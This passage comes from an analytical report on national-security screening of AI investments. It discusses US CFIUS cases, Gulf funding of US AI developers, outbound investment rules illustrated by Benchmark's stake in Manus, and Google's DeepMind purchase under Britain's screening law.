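Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that judges could not review the President's finding that the purchase threatened national security. Over the government's objection, the court let Suirui argue that the procedure had been unfair, but it rejected the argument because the committee had disclosed its concerns and its unclassified evidence and had given the companies a chance to respond. China gave Meta and Manus no published reasons, and they had no court to appeal to. American companies and their buyers have better procedural rights, but they too can do little to challenge the security judgement.

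Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years before the order. An AI developer's owner could see the research behind several generations of models in that time, so reopening an old deal may come too late to protect that research.

### HieFo

The HieFo order of January 2026 most closely fits the argument about development capacity. In April 2024 HieFo, a Californian company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought the digital chips business of Emcore, an American manufacturer. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026) gives the price of the whole business as $2.92 million, less than a sixth of what Meta paid per employee for Manus.

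The business designed and made indium phosphide chips, which optical networks use to convert electrical signals into light and back. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* cites the risks that HieFo might divert the chip supply away from the United States and that the deal might give it access to Emcore's "intellectual property, proprietary know-how, and expertise". HieFo had filed only after the committee's staff began investigating.

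This was an asset sale, but the assets included a factory and the design and processing operations, so HieFo acquired a working business. In its advice on the case, Paul, Weiss warns that small asset purchases and bankruptcy sales can attract the committee's attention if they offer a way to acquire sensitive capabilities. The committee could also take an interest if a failed AI start-up's creditors sold its code and research records to a foreign company that also hired the team.

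HieFo's founder was Emcore's former vice president of engineering, according to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026), so he probably had some of the know-how before the sale. He would keep that knowledge even if a forced sale took away the factory and the authority to direct its staff.

### No public order against a model developer

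Between 1990 and January 2026, American presidents published 11 orders against foreign deals. The orders concerned aircraft parts, wind farms, chips and chip-making equipment, hotel software, TikTok, a cryptocurrency mine, steel and video displays. No target was mainly in the business of training general-purpose AI models. TikTok came closest, because its recommendation system is a trained model.

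The lack of a presidential order is weak evidence of how the committee would treat such a sale. Most parties withdraw before a case reaches the president, and the committee keeps their filings secret. Chinese companies also have little reason to bid openly for OpenAI or Anthropic when refusal is almost certain. The foreign investments that have gone ahead are the best public evidence of what Washington will accept.

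### Why Washington accepts Gulf money

MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that also invested in TikTok's American venture, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round for Anthropic in September 2025. Both have also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The simplest explanation is the terms of the investment. A purely passive minority stake falls outside the 2018 law, however much the investor pays, and the 2025 investment policy welcomes such stakes from all foreign investors. They give the developer money for more chips without moving any of its development capacity abroad. By the reasoning about relative position, a $1 billion passive stake could strengthen the United States, while a much smaller stake that gives the investor regular research briefings could weaken it.

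Developers can build these limits into the shares they sell. CNBC reported in March 2024 that an Abu Dhabi state investor was buying about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares carried no voting rights, and Anthropic had ruled out selling to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The detailed terms of most Gulf investments are not public, so outsiders mostly have to trust that the investments are passive.

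Even an investor with no votes can gain influence if the company expects to need more money from it later. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power. He proposed accepting purely financial investments and refusing further demands. Refusing may be much harder when capital is scarce than when other investors are eager to buy shares.

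#### Microsoft and G42

The American government has also used Gulf countries' need for American technology to separate their companies from China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose Chinese links had worried American officials. CFIUS usually reviews foreign purchases of American companies, so this deal fell outside its normal work. The government's leverage came largely from its control over exports of advanced chips.

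G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and its investment arm had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, which they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

The G42 deal resembles a mitigation agreement, except that the foreign company accepted conditions to receive American technology. Outsiders can't fully assess the safeguards because the agreement is not public. In July 2024, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership went further.

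The America First Investment Policy made this kind of bargain a general principle, under which investors that keep their distance from China can expect easier treatment. Gulf investors are reviewed often. Those from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, almost as many as the 62 from Japan. The Treasury has also started a pilot programme in which trusted investors supply detailed information before they propose a deal. Covington finds that taking part requires considerable work and has not yet made reviews noticeably faster or more predictable.

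A weakness of this principle is that a fund can satisfy reviewers on the day it invests and form new Chinese partnerships afterwards. The harm should be small if the fund holds only passive shares. But if it receives research information, the government needs to keep overseeing it, and the number of inspections has just fallen by half.

### Anthropic's share structure

Anthropic's filing to go public on 26 October 2026 shows how a developer can sell shares without giving up control. Fortune describes the arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A company of the seven co-founders holds one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all other matters.

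The other shareholders together hold at most 49.9 percent of the votes on those matters, so a foreign fund could buy every share offered to the public and still be outvoted by the founders. Unless a contract also gave it a board seat or technical information, the purchase would probably give it neither control nor the rights that subject a minority stake to review.

The arrangement makes Anthropic hard to take over, but it was not designed as an investment control and has gaps if used as one:

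- The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing the special vote. A few people could then direct the company with a small financial stake in it.
- The special vote ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. A foreign shareholder that had been powerless might then have real influence without buying another share.
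- The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow amendments to it.
- Voting rules do nothing to stop staff from leaving or managers from sharing research with a foreign partner.

A government that relied on this structure would depend on the judgement of the founders and trustees. It would still need its own power to review a sale if they changed their minds.

### What screening costs companies

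In *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization* (2023), David Godsell, Ugur Lel and Darius Miller found that after a 2007 law strengthened CFIUS, foreign takeovers of companies in industries that mattered for national security fell relative to those in other industries. Shareholders of the companies in the security-related industries also lost money. Marc Frattaroli found a similar effect in France in *Does Protectionist Anti-Takeover Legislation Lead to Managerial Entrenchment?* (2020). The share prices of affected companies fell when the government gained the power to block foreign takeovers in more industries in 2014.

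American review of foreign buyers can reduce the value of a company's shares before anyone makes an offer, as China's limits on American buyers can. Buyers usually pay more than the market price, so the shares are worth less when a foreign bid is less likely.

Reviews can also delay deals. Government shutdowns forced CFIUS to pause the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total, and a start-up that is running out of cash may not survive such a wait. The committee reports that it cleared 67 percent of deals in the first stage, but its count excludes those days. Large companies can usually afford the lawyers and wait for a decision, whereas a company with forty staff may accept a lower offer from an American buyer to avoid the legal fees and the delay.

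Defenders of screening can reply that it may hurt shareholders without hurting the country. A foreign buyer may offer a high price because it wants to move the know-how home, and the sellers would not bear the resulting harm to national security. Some of the lost takeovers may also be ones the law was meant to discourage. The studies don't measure the harm that screening prevented, and much of the evidence about that harm is secret.

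The studies also mostly cover listed companies in older industries, in the years before the committee could review minority stakes. Since then, the leading AI developers have raised billions of dollars from passive foreign investors, so screening evidently hasn't cut them off from foreign capital. It probably does more harm to small, specialised start-ups like Lintel, whose most natural buyer may be a foreign manufacturer that wants control.

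## American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies

The United States also limits what its own investors may fund. Since January 2025, Americans have had to report some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies to the Treasury and have been barred from making others. China has large banks, state funds and venture-capital firms, so keeping American money out would not by itself leave a good Chinese developer short of funds. The government justifies the limits mainly by what investors provide besides money.

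### Help, contacts and reputation

President Biden's Executive Order 14105 of August 2023 addressed the "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments and that help companies succeed", according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The order's examples included standing, help with management, contacts among investors and recruits, and easier access to later funding. The White House also discussed these benefits in its strategy of August 2026, which added access to American talent, leading companies and consumers, and called the benefits a security weakness if they strengthen an adversary's armed forces or intelligence services.

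When an American fund buys into a Chinese start-up, American reviewers worry about what the company will learn from the investor, the reverse of their concern when Vasa buys into Lintel. A partner who has sat on the boards of several AI companies knows whom to hire, which customers to approach and when to raise money.

There is good evidence that such attention from investors helps companies, apart from the money. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend studied cases where a new airline route shortened the journey between a venture-capital firm and a company it had already funded. The companies then produced more patents and were more likely to reach a successful sale or share listing. Because the firms had already invested, the improvement probably came from the extra contact.

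The study also suggests that distant investors help start-ups less, and the flight from San Francisco to Beijing takes about 12 hours. A fund with an office in China could do much more for a start-up there than one whose partners visit twice a year. But a famous investor's name may impress recruits and other investors wherever its partners live.

### The rule of January 2025

The Treasury carried out the order through its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which took effect on 2 January 2025. Unlike CFIUS, the programme has no committee that reviews deals one by one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), though lawyers sometimes call it a "reverse CFIUS". Investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited or notifiable. They may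 make a notifiable investment but must report it after closing, as Dechert explains. The Treasury can void a prohibited investment or order the investor to sell.

For AI, the class depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much compute went into training it. An October 2026 proposal would remove those distinctions.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
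|---|---|---|
| AI meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if mostly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| AI meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
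| Any other AI system | Unrestricted | Prohibited |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 10,000 chips would reach the upper threshold in about 29 days, and 100 would reach the lower one in the same time.

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. DeepSeek has published both figures for V3, the model on which it built R1: 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. The product is

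6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

or a third of the amount that triggers a ban. The same sum for Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, gives about 3.0 × 10^24. So unless the developers intended their models for military or surveillance use, an American fund could have bought shares in either company on the strength of these models and simply sent the Treasury a notice.

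A fixed threshold also becomes more lenient as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If that rate still holds, a model just under the limit in October 2026 could match one that would have needed about six times as much compute when the rule took effect. Their plausible range gives about three to 18 times. The estimate comes from models released up to 2023, so it is only a rough guide.

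#### Exceptions

The Treasury said it focused on deals likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits", according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the exceptions follow from that aim. Americans may buy publicly traded shares, because a person who buys a few shares gives the company no advice. They may also put up to $2 million into a venture fund as limited partners, who supply money but do not manage the fund. Employees can accept shares as pay.

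The exception for listed shares is the most debatable. Buying shares from another shareholder gives the company nothing directly, but heavy demand for its shares makes it cheaper to raise new money. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether passive investment could still help develop Chinese technology with military uses. If it does, the argument about intangible benefits does not justify blocking a $3 million stake in a start-up while allowing a $300 million holding in a listed rival.

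The Treasury also tried to stop Americans from using foreign funds and companies to get around the rule. An American who helps run a foreign fund may not knowingly direct it to make an investment that would be illegal for Americans. An American parent company must try to prevent the foreign companies it controls from making such investments.

### Benchmark's investment in Manus

Benchmark's investment in Manus was the first prominent test of the new rule. In spring 2025 the firm led a $75 million funding round for the company, eight months before Meta bought it. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the deal and, if not, why not. The Treasury and Benchmark both declined to comment.

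Several American law firms had told Benchmark beforehand that it did not have to notify anyone, for two reasons. First, Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other companies' models. It used models from Anthropic and Alibaba and fine-tuned some of them, but did not train any large model itself. Second, Manus was not legally Chinese. Its parent company was in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in four countries, and Western companies ran the servers that held its data.

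The compute test fits a company like Manus badly because it measures the work of training a model, and Manus builds on models that others have already trained. If only Manus's own training counts, the total is probably tiny, although the product was good enough for Chinese state media to compare the company with DeepSeek. If the training of the underlying models counts as well, a Chinese start-up that put a simple chat window on a leading American model could exceed the upper threshold without training any model itself.

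Some evidence suggested that this later work could advance AI. Semafor noted that recent progress had come less from larger training runs and more from running models repeatedly until they reach a good answer, which is close to what an agent framework does. Ji Yichao, Manus's chief scientist, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities". The year before, Ji had released a series of open models in an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1. Manus later improved its agent considerably by changing only the framework.

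The second legal argument was weaker in substance than in form. Manus's core engineers were still in China when Benchmark invested, and a Chinese agency later decided that the company was Chinese enough for Beijing to reverse its sale. Benchmark's lawyers were answering a narrower question about where a company is incorporated and managed, and having a Cayman parent helped their case.

Other investors criticized the deal more bluntly. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital said it made "zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners assets to China, though not Chinese agents. Both compete with Benchmark for deals, but neither had an obvious stake in this one.

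Senator John Cornyn objected on social media that Americans were subsidising their biggest adversary in AI. He had made similar arguments for years. At Scott Bessent's confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said American investment had "fueled China's economic growth" (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn Questions Treasury Nominee Bessent on Outbound Investment Transparency*, 2025). In March, Cornyn and Representative Andy Barr introduced a bill to cover more AI models. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Barr cited the Manus round as a reason to pass the bill and described the company's product as militarised AI.

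Barr's description is doubtful, since Manus sold a tool for jobs such as market research. Even if it were accurate, it would have been a poor argument for a new law, because the existing rule already prohibited investment in AI meant for military use, however little compute went into it. The better argument for the bill was that an American firm could lawfully help a promising Chinese competitor that had no military customers.

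No public penalty followed the Treasury's questions. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows Chinese investment, says the Treasury struggled to justify its review because Manus was no longer formally based in China.

### The COINS Act and the proposed rule

Until December 2025 the programme was based on an executive order, which any president could have withdrawn. Congress then passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which authorises the programme by statute for seven years. The act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the technologies. It also authorised sanctions on certain companies with Chinese ties. It left the technical definitions to the Treasury, which has until 13 March 2027 to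 issue a final rule. According to Steptoe, the January 2025 rule remains in force until then.

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains the main change for AI, which is that Americans could no longer invest in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the administration's name for AI, however small the system or harmless its purpose. According to Rhodium Group, the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. Rhodium attributes the change to the speed of progress, which makes it hard to identify an advanced model by any single benchmark.

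A flat ban is easier for investors to follow, because they can easily find out whether a start-up makes AI but may struggle to find out how many operations it used to train its model. But the Treasury had once described its programme as narrow, and the new definition would cover a company whose robots sort tomatoes. It is hard to argue that an American investor in that company endangers the United States, unless any help to Chinese industry counts as a danger.

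Several other changes seem to respond to Manus:

- A company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever its formal head office was. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to prevent a second Manus.
- It would also count if a Chinese person or company could direct its management, by contract or otherwise. A founder's citizenship might therefore matter more than an address in Singapore.
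- Americans who hold senior posts in foreign companies would have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. At present they only have to keep out of prohibited ones.

The first change would have applied to Manus in April 2025, when much of the team was still in China. By December the staff were abroad, so only the second change might still have applied.

The proposal sets a minimum investment size, but reports differ on its effect. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) says the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (Radar Digital, 2026) says the exception removes only the duty to notify, so prohibited deals would remain prohibited whatever their size. If the second report is right, the minimum would not help AI investors, because all their deals would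 be prohibited.

#### The first penalty

The Treasury announced its first fine in October 2026. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes the case. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but Amidi did not report it, so the Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the amount invested. Under the October proposal, Amidi would have had to stop its fund from making the investment.

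That shows the Treasury will pursue small cases, though it may not be able to pursue many. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff. With few inspectors to enforce a broad ban, the Treasury depends heavily on investors' lawyers to do so.

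### How much American money went to Chinese AI

The best-known figures come from *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. From 2015 to 2021, American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies, or about 17 percent. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all the money the companies raised. About nine in ten of them were venture-capital deals.

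The $40.2 billion is the combined size of all investment rounds that included at least one American investor. A $100 million round counts in full even if the American contributed only $2 million. Politicians sometimes treat the whole sum as American money, but the data do not show how much of it came from Americans.

On these figures, the average deal with an American investor was worth about $100 million and the average deal without one about $37 million. American backing may attract other investors, which is the assumption behind the 2023 order, or American funds may prefer companies that are already large or fashionable. Both explanations fit the totals equally well, so more detailed data would be needed to separate them.

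American venture-capital investment in China fell sharply before Washington restricted it, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022 across all industries, according to the data firm PitchBook. China's slowing economy and Beijing's campaign against its own technology companies probably explain more of that fall than the American rule, which took effect two years later, although investors may also have expected restrictions. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HSG.

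A split also does not undo the help an American firm has already given. HSG, for example, learned the business as part of an American firm and kept its staff and contacts in China after the split. It had invested in Manus before Benchmark did, according to Foreign Investment Watch (2025), and it invested again after Meta's exit.

American investors have not left altogether. The US Treasury received about 100 notices of AI and chip investments in the programme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year. That figure is not really comparable with the yearly average of AI deals in Weinstein and Luong's count, though the two are almost the same, because the notices include chip companies and some AI deals need no notice. The number of notices also doesn't show whether the sums were closer to Amidi's $92,478 or to Benchmark's $75 million.

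### What Washington gives up

One objection to the limits is that other investors will replace the American ones. The Congressional Research Service records that American business groups accepted the original, narrower programme but worried that foreign companies would take any business Americans lost in China. Chinese investors replaced American money in Manus's funding round of October 2026. Officials can reply that this proves only that money is replaceable, which they never denied. Their case depends on whether Chinese, Gulf or European investors can also supply the advice and contacts that American investors provide. HSG's record suggests that some Chinese firms can, so the American contribution is probably worth less than it was in 2015.

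The objection is somewhat weaker if allies adopt similar rules. The COINS Act directs the government to seek such rules, and Skadden notes that the European Union has begun to consider its own programme. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use trade agreements to press its trading partners to adopt them, partly because foreign funds might otherwise see American executives as a liability.

The American government reviews small foreign stakes in American companies because a board seat gives access to research plans. An American on the board of a Chinese AI developer would likewise learn about its plans. But an investor normally owes the company confidentiality and profits from its success, so the government should not expect to learn much this way. The notices to the Treasury are a more dependable source, but if the October proposal made nearly all investment in Chinese AI illegal, the Treasury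 would no longer receive notices about investments that are now lawful.

Benchmark's influence on Manus is harder to judge. After Benchmark invested, Manus moved to Singapore, broke off its Chinese partnerships and sold itself to an American company. Blocking the funding round to protect American leadership might have prevented all of that. But nobody has shown that Benchmark asked for the move, and Manus had its own reason to leave because it depended on Western models. China later reversed the sale, and the company's closest ties are now to Beijing again.

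In May 2025, senators asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether deals like Benchmark's served the national interest. Semafor reports that Smith avoided judging the deal and urged them to keep bringing the world's best people to the United States, where investors would fund them. His advice fits the view that people are the scarcest part of an AI developer. It offers little guidance on founders who stay in China, some of whom may have no choice since Beijing restricted travel in 2026.

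Since April 2026 the Chinese government has reportedly told leading AI companies to refuse American money unless the government approves. The American government wants to stop Americans from investing because it would help China, while the Chinese government worries that the investment might harm China. If security depends only on the gap between the two countries, the two governments cannot both be right about the same investment. Both might still be acting sensibly, because neither knows in advance whether a given investor will teach a company more than it learns from it.

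## Google's purchase of DeepMind and Britain's later screening law

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up that became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The sale let a Californian company decide what the laboratory would work on and who could use the results. Britain and the United States are close allies, so the sale did not strengthen a rival. If it was still a mistake for Britain, governments have reason to worry about losing an AI developer even to a buyer from an allied country.

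### DeepMind in January 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build programs that could learn many different tasks. The company had no well-known product. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) reported for Reuters that DeepMind's website listed simulations, e-commerce and games as applications.

A month before the sale to Google, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which described a program that learned to play seven old video games by trial and error. The program received only the screen image, the score and the set of possible moves. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

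DeepMind also had staff with rare expertise. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, estimated in MIT Technology Review that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and that about a dozen of them worked at DeepMind, which had a staff of roughly 50.

Google did not disclose the price. The news site Re/code put it at $400 million and described the deal as largely a purchase of talent (relayed in Payne, 2014, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*). The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) gave a figure worth about $660 million at the time. These figures work out to $8 million to $13 million per employee, compared with about $19 million for Manus.

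British ministers had little power to stop the sale. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, they could usually intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger gave the companies at least a quarter of some British market. An exception covered defence contractors that held secret government information. DeepMind had hardly any sales and no known defence work. The government lowered the turnover threshold to £1 million for AI companies in 2020, but DeepMind's turnover in 2014 might have been below even that.

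The press treated the purchase mainly as a business story. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) linked it to Google's wish to predict what users wanted before they asked. Even with today's powers, ministers would have struggled to explain how DeepMind, which had taught computers to play the video game *Breakout*, affected national security.

### What happened under Google

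DeepMind stayed in London and grew from dozens of employees to thousands. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

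Google gradually tightened its control. DeepMind's managers spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its American research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis, who is British, runs the combined organisation from London and directs much more AI research than he did in 2014. But he reports to Google's chief executive in California, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the results.

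The change of owner also affected what the technology may be used for. According to *Time*, Google promised DeepMind's founders in 2014 that it would not use their work for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025. British ministers had no say in that decision, though some may have welcomed it, since their own armed forces also want AI.

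### Did Britain lose its leading laboratory?

Ian Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired the government's AI taskforce, thought Google's purchase of DeepMind was a serious loss for Britain. In his essay *AI Nationalism* (2018), he used DeepMind as an example of a company that countries would become less willing to let foreign buyers acquire. He expected AI to become so important to economic and military power that governments would treat their best AI developers as national assets.

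Hassabis defended the sale to David Rowan in a 2015 *Wired* profile, saying that building a business as large as Google would have taken the years he wanted to spend on research. Google already had the money and the computers. Hassabis chose the buyer and profited from the sale, so he is not neutral, but there is evidence for his view.

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and that year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. Few British investors would have covered such losses for a company without a product. DeepMind also benefited from Google's chips. Silver and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 of them to generate practice games for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and Google did not sell that type of chip to anyone.

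AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence that DeepMind needed Google's computers. Jumper and colleagues (2021) trained it in about 11 days on hardware that DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 ordinary AI chips. An independent company could have rented that much computing power, but it would still have had to pay a large team for years of experiments before the final run.

Nobody can rerun history with an independent DeepMind, but some comparisons help:

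- **The other bidder.** Facebook also wanted DeepMind, and USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) relays analysts' view that Google offered better terms. If Britain had refused only Google, another American company might have bought the laboratory.
- **OpenAI.** It started as an independent laboratory in 2015 and within four years needed $1 billion from Microsoft. It kept its own management, so a laboratory could raise large sums without selling itself outright. But it did so in San Francisco, and five years after DeepMind's sale.
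- **Dailymotion.** In 2013 a French minister stopped the American company Yahoo from buying most of this video site. The French group Vivendi bought it two years later, and it never came close to YouTube. The site might have failed under Yahoo too, but keeping it French did not make it a leader.

DeepMind probably reached its best-known results some years earlier because Google owned it. The case for regretting the sale is stronger for the period since about 2019, when investors began to put billions into independent laboratories and Britain had no large one for them to fund.

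#### Sales to rivals and sales to allies

A sale to a rival changes the home country's relative position by *c* − *a* − *b*: what it wins back by reinvesting, less what it loses and what the buyer's country gains. If an ally buys the developer, *b* no longer counts against the home country, which may even be able to use a share of it, *s*. The change is then

*c* − *a* + *s* × *b*.

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 15 and *c* is 3. A sale to a rival leaves the home country 22 points worse off. A sale to an ally leaves it half a point better off if the ally shares half of its gain, but four points worse off if the ally shares only a fifth.

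On this view, the loss matters even when the buyer is friendly, though far less than when the buyer is a rival. How much it matters depends largely on how reliably the ally shares. Britain has done fairly well so far. Anyone can use AlphaFold's database of protein structures, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models. The company also kept skilled jobs in London, which reduces *a*.

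But an ally can change its policy. In June 2026, an order to Anthropic affected foreign users of its models. A similar order to Google could cut British users off from models that people in London helped to build.

### The National Security and Investment Act

Britain's current screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, took effect on 4 January 2022. It does not apply to the DeepMind sale, because the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) exempts deals completed before 12 November 2020.

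The Act requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire certain stakes in companies that work in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. This applies when a buyer's shares or votes rise above 25 or 50 percent or reach 75 percent, or when its votes allow it to pass or block company resolutions. A deal that goes ahead without the required approval is void. The rules apply to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

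The legal definition of AI is in the UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). It covers technology that lets a device or software do three things in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive its surroundings through data
- interpret data by automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

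The first test could cover much ordinary software, so the regulations add a second. The company must research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A British company like Lintel would probably qualify because it works on robots. It is less clear whether DeepMind would have qualified in 2014, when its programs played games.

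Many companies told the government that the definition was too broad or too technical, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2026). The government plans to focus on companies that develop or modify advanced AI and to exclude those that only use off-the-shelf tools. The new wording should fit a laboratory like DeepMind much better. Ashurst notes that these changes need secondary legislation, which the government intended to bring before Parliament later in 2026.

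#### Deals outside compulsory notification

Ministers can also "call in" a deal for a full review if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security, even when nobody had to notify the government of the deal. They can do so for up to five years after completion, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The power covers smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy.

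If Vasa bought 13 percent of a British Lintel and took one board seat, it would not have to notify anyone. Ministers could call in the purchase for review only if Vasa gained real influence over the company. American law can cover such a stake simply because the board seat gives access to research plans.

The British law is also broader in that it covers assets, including land, equipment, and ideas, information or techniques with economic value, such as source code and designs. Britain could therefore probably review the sale of a copy of Lintel's weights, though the United States probably could not review it as a takeover. Employees are neither companies nor assets under the Act. British competition officials treated Microsoft's hiring of a team from the start-up Inflection as a merger, but under a different law.

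The government has up to 30 working days to decide whether to call in a deal for a full assessment. The assessment can take up to 30 more working days, and the government can extend it by another 45. The government then either clears the deal or makes a final order that imposes conditions on the deal, blocks it or reverses it.

### What the figures show about AI

Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) gives the share of called-in deals linked to AI. Multiplying that share by the total number of called-in deals gives a rough count.

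| Year to 31 March | Deals called in | Share linked to AI | AI-linked deals | Final orders in all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41 | 15% | about 6 | 5 |
| 2025 | 56 | 21% | about 12 | 17 |
| 2026 | 60 | 7% | about 4 | 9 |

The fall in the latest year was only about eight deals. A deal can also count under several areas, so an "AI" deal may involve a weapons company that uses some image recognition.

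None of the nine final orders in the latest year concerned AI. The year before, final orders covered every sensitive area except synthetic biology and transport, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025), so at least one concerned AI. AI accounted for 29 percent of the 35 cases that closed that year without an order, or about ten. So reviewers have looked at a fair number of AI deals and mostly let them through.

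The buyer's nationality affects the outcome more than one would expect from the rules. Buyers linked to China accounted for 2 percent of accepted notifications in the latest year but 30 percent of deals called in for full review. Freshfields' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) found that all eight deals the government had blocked or reversed involved buyers linked to China or Russia. But buyers from the United States, Germany, Canada and Britain itself have also received final orders.

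In practice, Britain blocks sales to rivals and attaches conditions to some sales to other buyers. The conditions can require buyers to protect sensitive information or tell the government before they take certain steps. This fits the view that a purchase by an ally can do harm, but that conditions can usually limit the harm. The record may understate how often allies meet resistance, because companies sometimes drop a deal during a review, as they did with four called-in deals in the latest year.

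If Google tried to buy DeepMind today, ministers would probably approve the deal, perhaps with conditions. The Act allows final orders only for risks to national security, so ministers could not refuse merely to keep a promising company British. They could argue that losing the laboratory was such a risk, but making that argument in 2014 would have required them to foresee most of the next decade of AI research.

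Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government announced that the officials who screen investments would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department. That department may understand technology companies better, but it also has more reason to want foreign investment.

### The Manchester licence

The first deal that Britain blocked under the Act was a licensing agreement rather than a takeover. On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company that makes three-dimensional images for architects and animators.

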